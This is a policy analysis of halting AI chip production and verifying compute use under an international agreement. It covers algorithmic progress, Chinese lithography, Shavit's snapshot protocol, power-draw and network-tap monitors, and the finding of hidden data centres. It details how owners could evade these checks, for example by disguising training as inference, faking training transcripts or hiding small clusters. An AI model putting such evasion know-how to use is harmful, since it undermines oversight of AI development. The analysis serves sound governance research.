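Published estimates of the algorithmic gain are close to the one in this example. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, taken from Ho and colleagues (2024). Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate about 3.5-fold. The 2.5-fold yearly growth matches Epoch AI's figures for recent chip sales. The retirement rate is less certain. Scher and colleagues say only that AI chips typically last a few years. A four-year life would mean retiring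 about a quarter of them each year.

A sixfold gain is a pessimistic assumption, included because progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, alone reduced operations by a factor of 7.2. The table shows effective compute after three years as a multiple of its starting level.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Halt, 10% of chips retired a year | Halt, 25% retired a year | No halt, stock grows 2.5-fold a year |
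|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 20 | 11 | 420 |
| 3.5-fold | 31 | 18 | 670 |
| 6-fold | 157 | 91 | 3,400 |

With 10 per cent retirement, the halt cuts effective compute after three years by a factor of about 21, whatever the algorithmic gain. The length of the delay, however, depends on the gain. Developers would need about six years to reach the level they would otherwise have reached in three if the gain is threefold, and just under five years if it is sixfold.

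The 10 per cent column is probably closer to what would happen in the first years of a halt. Most of the chips are less than two years old, and owners who could not buy replacements would have good reason to keep old ones running.

### Would algorithms improve more slowly without new chips?

The calculation treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a halt might slow their work. Whitfill and colleagues model progress as:

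dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the growth rate of experimental compute halves, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too.

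If E stops growing altogether, algorithms still improve, but more and more slowly. Solving the equation for constant E gives:

A(t) / A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate at the start. A 3.5-fold yearly gain corresponds to a g of about 1.25. For illustration, take β = 1. Algorithms would then become about 4.8 times as efficient in three years, compared with 43 times at the old pace. With 10 per cent of chips retiring each year, effective compute would grow about 3.5-fold, where the table has 31-fold.

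Whitfill and colleagues estimated how a slowdown in compute growth would affect the time horizon of AI systems. This measure, developed by the research organisation METR, is the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a skilled person would need. The researchers compared a projection of the 2019 to 2025 trend with one that allowed for the slower compute growth OpenAI itself expected. The slowdown moved the projected arrival of a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay was seven years. A complete halt in compute growth should cause a longer delay under the same model.

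The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of its predictions on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same while training compute varies. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to the one they expected, but they do not consider the test decisive. They also assume that compute is the bottleneck in research. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems take over the research and quickly improve their own algorithms without more hardware. If AI systems doing research can substitute for large numbers of experiments, progress could continue long after chip production stopped.

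Experimental compute could also keep growing for a while after a halt in chip production. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They could increase their share three- to fivefold by buying or renting the rest, even if no new chips were made.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives more reason for doubt. It catalogues past innovations, estimates how many of them researchers could have developed under various compute limits, and concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, the amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation is growing and on current trends would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, so a limit at that level might have some effect. A production halt would not impose such a limit, because the present stock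 would be enough for 40,000 clusters of that size, though researchers would have to compete with everyone else who wanted chips.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concerns the size of the experiments behind particular innovations, while the model of Whitfill and colleagues concerns the total compute available for research. A halt would restrict the total much more than the size of any one experiment. It would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress, but nobody can say with confidence how much.

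This affects how long a halt would be useful. Barnett and colleagues claim that a moratorium on production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow nearly 100,000-fold in ten years. With the slowing in the β = 1 example, it would grow only about fivefold. A delay of decades is plausible only if progress slows about as much as in the second case, or if dangerous AI needs vastly more compute than anyone has today. Barnett and both co-authors also contributed to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which does not rely on either condition and bans some algorithmic research outright.

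### Could China make AI chips without foreign equipment?

A halt would be much weaker if a major chip-making country stayed outside it. To encourage countries to join, Scher and colleagues would forbid members to sell chips or chip-making machines to non-members. Members could also stop renting cloud capacity to non-members. Taiwan is a special case because it is home to TSMC but few countries recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could formally declare itself bound by the rules and accept inspections.

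China is the country best placed to continue alone. Huawei's Ascend chips made up about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. If their share of computing capacity was similar, they provided the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s that year. Connected in one cluster, they could match the computation used in the largest known training run in about three weeks.

Chinese manufacturers still depend on imported machines. Export controls prevent ASML from selling them extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) equipment. According to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ “trái tim” của cỗ máy EUV* (2026), they make advanced chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which have to pattern the same layer several times to produce fine features. Chinese companies have begun to make their own DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the programme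 as moving towards limited commercial deployment. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

China is doing better with other equipment. James reports that its toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add material on the wafer. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* (2026) cites a Bernstein Research forecast that domestic suppliers will have 52 per cent of the Chinese market for wafer-making equipment in 2028, up from an estimated 28 per cent in 2026. Even then, lithography would probably remain the weakest area.

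A Chinese EUV machine is further off. In 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up that grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory, exhibited a prototype of the light source for one. The company says that 90 per cent of the components are Chinese. Soha reports that the company's low-power model produces just over 15 watts, whereas ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018. Langdao Silex expects to be able to mass-produce a light source in three to five years. A complete machine also needs extremely precise optics and a stage that moves the wafer, and ASML's contains hundreds of thousands of parts from more than 800 suppliers. DonanımHaber's *Çin'den gelişmiş çip üretimi için kritik adım* (2026) cites unnamed assessments that a commercially usable Chinese EUV machine is eight to ten years away.

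Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told investors that China still had a very long way to go. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the difference in power and the number of missing parts support his claim. He also argued that Chinese customers have little incentive to develop alternatives while they can buy from ASML. A production limit that cut off their remaining supplies could therefore speed up the Chinese programme.

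On this evidence, China could perhaps make modest numbers of AI chips with mostly domestic equipment around the end of the decade. Production on TSMC's scale looks unlikely before the mid-2030s. But China could evade a limit before either date, because its factories already have many foreign DUV machines that will keep working after sales stop. A halt meant to last more than a few years would need China to join and allow inspectors in its plants.

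### Economic cost and the problem of shared factories

The industry sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in mid-2025. At that price, a production halt would have cost chipmakers at most about $120 billion in sales for the quarter. The actual loss would be lower, because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar. Governments could compensate the companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the United States paid farmers to grow less.

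Limiting chip production would harm people who would have used the chips, as well as the companies that lose sales. *Slowing Moore's Law* concedes that regulating chip factories would have enormous consequences, would probably keep processing power expensive, and would hurt the developing world among others. It adds that "poverty kills" and that any delay in economic growth does too. Algorithms that need less compute would offset part of this harm by letting hospitals and scientists do more with the chips they have, but they would also weaken a halt in production by letting AI developers do the same.

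A halt would cost far more if it also stopped the production of phones, cars and ordinary computers. This is a reasonable concern because the same factories make their chips and AI chips. Scher and colleagues reply that the chips are easy to tell apart. Current AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect factories to keep making other chips while inspectors check that none are specialised for AI. A halt would still hurt a few scientific users, who run weather and physics simulations on AI chips.

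This reply is convincing for today's chips, but companies would start designing around the definition as soon as a halt took effect. They might, for example, sell a powerful processor with ordinary memory as a gaming or workstation chip, then connect thousands of them. Such a system would be slower and less efficient, though better algorithms could make up for that over time. Scher and colleagues accept that chip designs will change and leave the exact definitions to an annex, which the parties would have to keep up to date. Limits on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would help. Phone processors can do without the kinds that AI chips use, so regulators could restrict both while leaving most of logic factories' output alone.

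Factories that make both AI chips and phone processors would also keep the machines and engineers needed to switch back to AI chips quickly. Closing these factories would remove that risk, but it would also end their production of phone processors. Memory and packaging lines that serve only AI chips are easier to close, and a government that wanted to resume AI chip production would have to restart those lines as well.

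## Verifying how chips are used

A limit on chip production would not stop existing chips from running, so a government would still have to check what they compute. Inspectors must be able to tell permitted work from forbidden work, even though the chips' owner may want to mislead them.

### From a chip registry to a complete account

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP and a company owns 100,000 H100s. Inspectors need a registry that lists each chip, its owner and its location, and they have to confirm that the chips are there. The company then declares what it ran. Inspectors need evidence that this declaration is true, for instance that a job listed as answering customers' questions was not training a model. They also need evidence that the chips ran no undeclared jobs.

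A failure at any of these steps can make the others ineffective. For example, a perfect record of declared work is of little use if the company has another 50,000 chips that are missing from the registry. Finding undeclared sites takes different methods from checking known ones.

Showing that nothing else ran mostly means accounting for the chips' time, which researchers call compute accounting. The company's chips have 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors confirm declared work that fills 98 per cent of them, 1.44 million chip-hours remain unexplained. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, that is enough for about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the limit. But a company could reach the limit by using its unexplained time for the same run over five months, and five such companies working together could reach it in 30 days. The gap inspectors can tolerate at one data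 centre therefore depends on how much unexplained capacity exists elsewhere.

### Shavit's protocol

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a protocol for detecting large training runs, and many later proposals build on it. Shavit compares the problem to nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, so inspectors have to find out how the owner used the equipment.

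In the protocol's first step, the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, pauses the work at random moments and copies the model weights held in memory. It then computes a hash, a short string that identifies the weights because any change to them would change it. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust, while the owner keeps the weights. The timing must be random because an owner who knew when the next snapshot was due could put other weights in memory beforehand.

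The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the training data in the order used, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the owner must produce the transcript of a run that leads to weights matching that hash. A true transcript shows how much compute and what data the run used, so inspectors can check whether it followed the rules.

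Inspectors must then check whether the transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so they pick a few pairs of neighbouring saved copies, repeat the training between them, and check that the result is close to what the owner recorded. They do this in a trusted cluster, a small set of isolated machines that both sides have agreed to trust. The owner hands over hashes of the transcript in advance and loads the data itself only inside the cluster. Inspectors learn whether the checks succeeded but do not see the data.

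Finally, Shavit proposes that governments track each chip from the factory to its owner and record it in a directory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, confirming the serial numbers, reading the logs and looking for signs of tampering.

The size of the sample follows from a short calculation. If a share q of all chips holds evidence of a forbidden run and inspectors examine s chips at random, then:

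chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − q)^s

For a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run, the number of chips inspected, s, must be about 2.3 ÷ q, where q is the share of all chips that hold a snapshot from the run. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread over 30 days needs about 3,900 H100s at peak speed, or roughly one in 10,000 of the present stock of 40 million H100-equivalents. Shavit assumes that each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of the chips in the run would log at least one during the 30 days. Inspectors would then have to examine about 25,000 chips a month, or 306,000 a year. Shavit also assumes that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which means about 306 inspectors would be needed. Shavit's own example, with a somewhat smaller stock, required 232. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

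A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require ten times as many inspectors, and a limit of 10^26 a tenth as many. The number of inspectors needed also grows in proportion to the world's computing capacity. The calculation covers only runs that continue to at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit can't show that the run broke it.

Shavit acknowledges that the protocol has open problems, the hardest of which is detecting fake training transcripts. Researchers had already produced fakes that passed earlier versions of the re-running test, and a state might spend more on a convincing fake than it spent on the original run. Shavit suggests that owners commit to their data and settings before training starts, and that inspectors keep some of their tests secret. An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its logging, so the protocol also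 needs inspectors to check chips for damage. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features. Chips also run other heavy calculations, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell these from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The protocol would then give assurance only about the chips that an owner submits to it.

### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats methods like Shavit's as part of a larger system. Drawing on 18 expert interviews and a literature review, it describes six layers of verification, of which three are technical and three depend on people.

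The first layer is security features built into AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing runs code in a protected area of the chip that can certify what it ran. These features could give the most direct evidence that the chips did the declared work, with the smallest margin of error. But a state would have to trust a chip supplier that a rival may have influenced, and owners might have to replace chips that lack these features.

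The second layer is network taps, separate devices on the cables between chips that record the data the chips exchange. Inspectors can then check whether that data fits the declared work. The third layer combines re-running the declared work with analogue sensors, such as power meters. Re-running shows that the declared work is real, and the sensors show whether it accounts for all the computation in the building. Owners could add some versions of both layers to existing data centres.

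The fourth layer is whistleblower programmes, which cover every kind of breach because employees can report false declarations, secret training runs or hidden data centres. How well they work depends on how many people a cheat has to involve and how loyal those people are. The fifth layer is interviews, in which inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies, but these fail if the staff lie well. The sixth layer is national intelligence agencies, which can search for all kinds of breach without the other state's permission, but a government may struggle to convince third parties with secret evidence.

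Baker and colleagues claim that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, but no layer is close to that at present. They say that cheats will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until research has made substantial progress, and that the effectiveness of the other three is unclear.

### Inspectors and location checks

Inspectors could start work immediately if governments let them into data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that they count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. It argues that such access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. But counting chips does not show what they compute, so it covers only the first two steps, the registry and the location.

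A chip can also prove its location remotely. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip replies with a signature made with a secret key that only this chip holds. The time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Slow equipment can only make the chip seem further away. By timing replies to several servers, inspectors can narrow the area enough to tell which country a chip is in, at least away from borders, but not which building.

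Remote checks need no entry to the data centre and reveal little to a foreign government. They depend on the chip's key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could answer from another place. Chips already in use may not protect their keys well enough, and Scher and Thiergart expect remote checks to need either new chips or a second processor beside each old one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility, rates software versions as near-term and versions built into the hardware as needing more research. Bills in the US Congress would require some form of location check for exported chips.

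### Measuring power

Training and inference draw power in different patterns, which a meter outside the chip can record without relying on the owner's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings with 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

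Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the hardest one. An additional rule raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A chip's self-reported readings are less useful, and its owner could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a study by Rahman and Tajdari in which such readings identified about 98 per cent of workloads on average but only 43 per cent for the hardest disguise.

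Monitoring software trained on known ways of disguising a workload may miss new ones. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore built a monitor using only recordings of permitted work on an H200, and it flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

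That is an excellent result for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is rough because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could monitor only a sample of chips or ignore brief alarms, but nobody has yet shown how the method performs on a large cluster.

The method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. Inspectors have to make this recording on the owner's chips, where the owner may interfere. In one of Kimpson's tests with a flawed recording, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so inspectors would have had no sign that it had stopped working. Inspectors can guard against some of these flaws by running a known training job to check that the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found at least one flaw that this test does not detect.

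A meter on the power supply to a whole building would be less intrusive than a probe on every server. Large training runs alternate between calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication, which uses less, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed software that tracks this cycle as its speed varies. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. However, all the power data were simulated, and other machines with a similar power cycle would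 also set off the alarm.

These experiments concern the kind of work a chip is doing. A limit in FLOP also requires inspectors to know the amount, and power is a poor guide to that because the energy needed for one operation varies with the type of calculation and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived an upper limit on what an owner could hide:

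hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Overhead covers everything besides computation, such as cooling. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips put the limit at 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so power readings alone rule out very little. The limit can exceed 1 because chips work faster in some number formats than in others. It falls to 0.059 when inspectors can also re-run the declared work under known conditions and the owner accepts further restrictions.

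Even a margin of 0.059 may be too large. At a cluster of 100,000 H100s, it would let the owner hide up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at peak speed. Inspectors could then enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP at that cluster for several months, but not a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

### Recording and limiting network traffic

Network taps give inspectors a record of data instead of an indirect physical signal. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that would hash everything passing through the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The owner would store the data, and the inspectors would keep only the hashes. The inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether running the declared work on those inputs produces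 those outputs.

The number of random checks inspectors need depends on the smallest share of false records they want to detect, and hardly at all on the volume of traffic. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of finding at least one. If the share is smaller, inspectors need proportionally more checks for the same chance.

Cankaya and colleagues also try to avoid a dispute over who builds the device. Passive optical splitters would let the owner confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, so neither side would need to trust the other's processors. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In a separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at a data centre's boundary would add less than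 0.01 per cent to its upfront cost. Taps between chips are harder because those cables carry far more data.

A tap at the boundary makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building without leaving a record, but only if guards or cameras ensure that nobody carries out a storage drive. It does not prevent the training itself. It would do less against an owner who wanted to use the model inside the same data centre, although the model's answers would still have to pass through the tap.

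Limiting traffic is simpler than analysing it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Plan A would likewise remove the fast network between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Sending written answers to users requires little data, but chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. At a limit of 10 megabytes per second, one full update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours.

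Scher and Thiergart think such limits require physical access and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to code. The limits would become less effective if developers learned to train well with fewer or smaller updates, and they would hinder permitted services that send a lot of video. Plan A would add regular wipes of each rack's memory to prevent forbidden work from accumulating there. An initial test by the engineering company Amodo Design suggests that it takes about a day for an owner to wipe the memory and prove it, which is too slow to repeat often.

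### Re-running declared work

Re-running is the strongest test of whether a declaration is true, but it requires the most sensitive access. The owner has to load weights, data and code into a cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" between rival states.

Even an honest re-run may not match the original exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) traces much of the problem to how the chip's specialised circuits add up long series of numbers. Different hardware rounds the sums slightly differently, and over a long run these differences can produce different weights. Inspectors can accept results that are close, but a wide tolerance gives a cheat room to alter the record. They can instead reproduce the original chip's rounding, but to do this they need to know how its circuits work.

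Prototypes so far are small, and most come from work on commercial cloud computing, where customers want to know whether a provider did the work they paid for. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes an audit of fine-tuning (additional training) on a model with 7 billion weights. After the provider had sealed its records, the software drew ten training steps to check. It accepted seven and stopped at the eighth, after replaying 34 steps in all. The whole training run took about six minutes on one machine, whereas a frontier run takes months on many thousands of chips.

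Inspectors can reduce the work by checking only part of each step. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the values that pass between blocks of a model's layers, and the customer has one block recomputed in a protected area of a processor. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid re-running a calculation by proving mathematically that it is correct without revealing the data behind it, but they take a lot of computation to produce. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports 803 seconds for one proof and presents a lighter method that adds less than 1 per cent overhead for the provider. These are its developers' own measurements, and they concern inference, not the training of large models.

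### Hardware-enabled mechanisms

If the hardware recorded or restricted its use, inspectors would need to visit less often. The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a secure processor sits beside each AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. Because the processor is programmable, the parties could change the rules without replacing the hardware.

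FlexHEGs require the owner to accept a device on every chip, but inspectors would not need to see the owner's data. The main difficulty is trust in the device, because if one country builds it, the other will suspect a hidden fault, which nobody could repair after installation. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary who interferes during design or manufacture.

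Much of the hardware needed to verify inference already exists. Some current chips can run a model in a protected area and certify which model produced an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer this to customers using models through their standard interfaces, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any such service. It estimates that providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.

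### How soon each method could be ready

| Method | Access needed | Readiness in 2026 and estimated development time |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Entry to data centres | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Contact with staff | Usable now, effectiveness unclear |
| Remote location checks | A secure key on each chip, no entry | Near-term in software, more research for built-in versions |
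| Power measurement | Sensors on servers or the building's supply | Meters usable now, detection of disguised training tested only on single chips and in simulation |
| Bandwidth limits | Control of the data centre's network | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Network taps at the boundary | Every cable leaving the site | Design stage, a few months for a demonstration device |
| Re-running | Weights, data and code in a trusted cluster | Small prototypes, years of work |
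| Certified inference | Security features on the chip | Two to three years |
| FlexHEG | A device on every AI chip | Research stage, under two years to design and test one version |

The shorter estimates cover building a device but not proving that it can withstand a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart made their two-year estimate for FlexHEGs in November 2024, and in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed the mechanism as requiring research. The estimate is better read as the time needed once someone funds the work properly. A demonstration tap could be ready in months, but most of the methods Scher and Thiergart discuss need years of research and development before anyone can use them.

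*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also finds that the methods available now mostly provide monitoring and administrative control, while those most needed for treaties are still being researched. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing. An agreement signed in 2026 would therefore have to begin with inspectors, cameras, meters and interviews.

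### When more components help

Adding components to a verification system can strengthen or weaken it, depending on how they are connected. The five steps from the registry to the complete account form a chain, so all of them must work. If each has an independent 95 per cent chance of working, all five will work about 77 per cent of the time (0.95^5). Adding another necessary step would lower that figure.

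Adding layers that can each detect the same breach makes a breach more likely to be caught, because a cheat has to get past all of them. Suppose each layer misses 20 per cent of breaches. If the misses are independent, two layers both miss 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), and six layers all miss about 0.006 per cent.

The result changes if the layers share a flaw. Let c be the share of breaches that the flaw hides from every layer at once, m the chance that a layer misses one of the remaining breaches for reasons of its own, and n the number of layers. Then:

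share of breaches that every layer misses = c + (1 − c) × m^n

In every column of the table, a single layer misses 20 per cent. In the middle column, a shared flaw causes half of each layer's misses, so c is 10 per cent and m is about 11 per cent.

| Number of layers | Independent layers | Half of misses from a shared flaw | All misses from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
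| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 10.0% | 20% |

When the layers partly share a flaw, the second layer adds most of the benefit and the last three add almost none. Adding five more layers doesn't help at all if they fully share the flaw.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". This is plausible between the technical layers and those based on people, because a fault in a chip does not stop an engineer from talking to an inspector. It is less convincing within each group. Chip features, taps and sensors on declared sites all miss chips that are absent from the registry. Taps and sensors also need a trusted cluster to analyse their data, and if both use the same cluster, both can fail when one side corrupts it. Whistleblowing and interviews both yield less information if a state frightens its engineers into silence.

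Some combinations of checks that look redundant depend on every check working. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, re-running the declared work, along with other restrictions, cut the amount of compute that an owner could hide from 1.16 to 0.059 of capacity. Neither re-running nor a power meter could achieve this alone. Re-running confirms the declared work, while the meter limits what else the chips could have done, so the meter cannot make up for a failure in re-running.

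More layers also produce more false alarms. If six independent layers each raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of honest inspections, about 6 per cent of those inspections will produce at least one. Waiting for two layers to agree before accusing anyone would reduce false accusations to about 0.15 per cent of honest inspections, and the six layers would still miss only about 0.16 per cent of breaches. But this works only if the layers are independent. If they share all their flaws, the system still misses 20 per cent of breaches, and a common fault could make two layers raise the same false alarm.

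Adding a mediocre layer with different weaknesses can therefore help more than adding a good one that repeats existing weaknesses. Suppose three technical layers share all their flaws and together miss 20 per cent of breaches. A fourth layer with the same flaws would leave that figure unchanged. A whistleblower programme that misses half of all breaches, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to 10 per cent.

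## Finding chips outside the regime

Meters, network taps and re-running only reveal what happens at sites inspectors already know about, so an agreement also needs a way to find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, argue that finding these chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less compute.

### Three problems and their breaking points

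Their analysis starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the task into three problems. Preventing escape means ensuring that no monitored facility breaks the rules. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means ensuring that newly made chips go only to monitored facilities. Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing undeclared chips so that the authorities can monitor or dismantle them.

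Each policy has an enforcement breaking point, the compute threshold at which it stops working. Suppose a government can find any site with at least 10,000 chips but nothing smaller. It can enforce a rule that only clusters of at least 50,000 chips can break. If better algorithms let 5,000 chips do the same work, the government will miss some clusters that can break the rule.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the controls on escape and acquisition to hold up better as the threshold falls. Inspectors who monitor every chip at a site can keep doing so at any threshold, though at greater cost because more parties become able to cheat. If doubts remain about a site, its operator can cut the power to all its chips from one point. New chips come from a few factories, and governments can halt production wherever tracking fails. A very low threshold would eventually make small secret chip factories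 useful for cheating, but these would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

This ranking rests partly on assumption. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a combination of cameras, sensors, chip features and re-running as technically sufficient at declared sites, although some of these methods exist only as prototypes. Cutting the power would work today, but it would also stop the permitted work that verification is meant to protect. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, disputes over sovereignty, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Any of these could make an agreement fail well before hidden data centres became too small to find.

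### What eight proposals cover

Koopmanschap and Barten also sorted the policies in eight proposals for international agreements under the three sub-problems. Seven of the proposals would send inspectors to data centres, and six would use satellites to look for undeclared ones. Only the "pause button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues include production caps. The pause button has no policy for finding hidden capacity, so only the draft treaty would both limit the supply of chips and search for those already hidden.

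The comparison shows which policies each proposal includes, but not whether they would work. Four of the eight proposals describe verification methods rather than complete agreements, which helps explain why so few mention production caps. Still, most of these proposals would leave a government with no agreed production limit to rely on if new chips began to go missing.

### How small a data centre can be and still be found

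The main signs of an undeclared data centre are its heat and electricity use. Both are lower for smaller centres, as the table shows.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Visible equipment | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant, generators, substation | Large cryptocurrency mines, heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, factories, large campuses |
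| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial premises |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents is conspicuous because it has a lot of cooling equipment for a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten put its floor area at roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is suspicious.

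A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers like those on a hospital or a mid-size office. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with the kind of air-conditioning unit found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Aerial photographs show more detail than satellite images, but they don't help much if the equipment is ordinary.

Electricity records have the same weakness. A data centre uses power at a steady rate day and night, while consumption at most commercial buildings falls when people go home. But paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every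 data centre above 10 megawatts, but visiting all those above 0.1 megawatts would take far more people and would still miss a cluster inside an ordinary warehouse.

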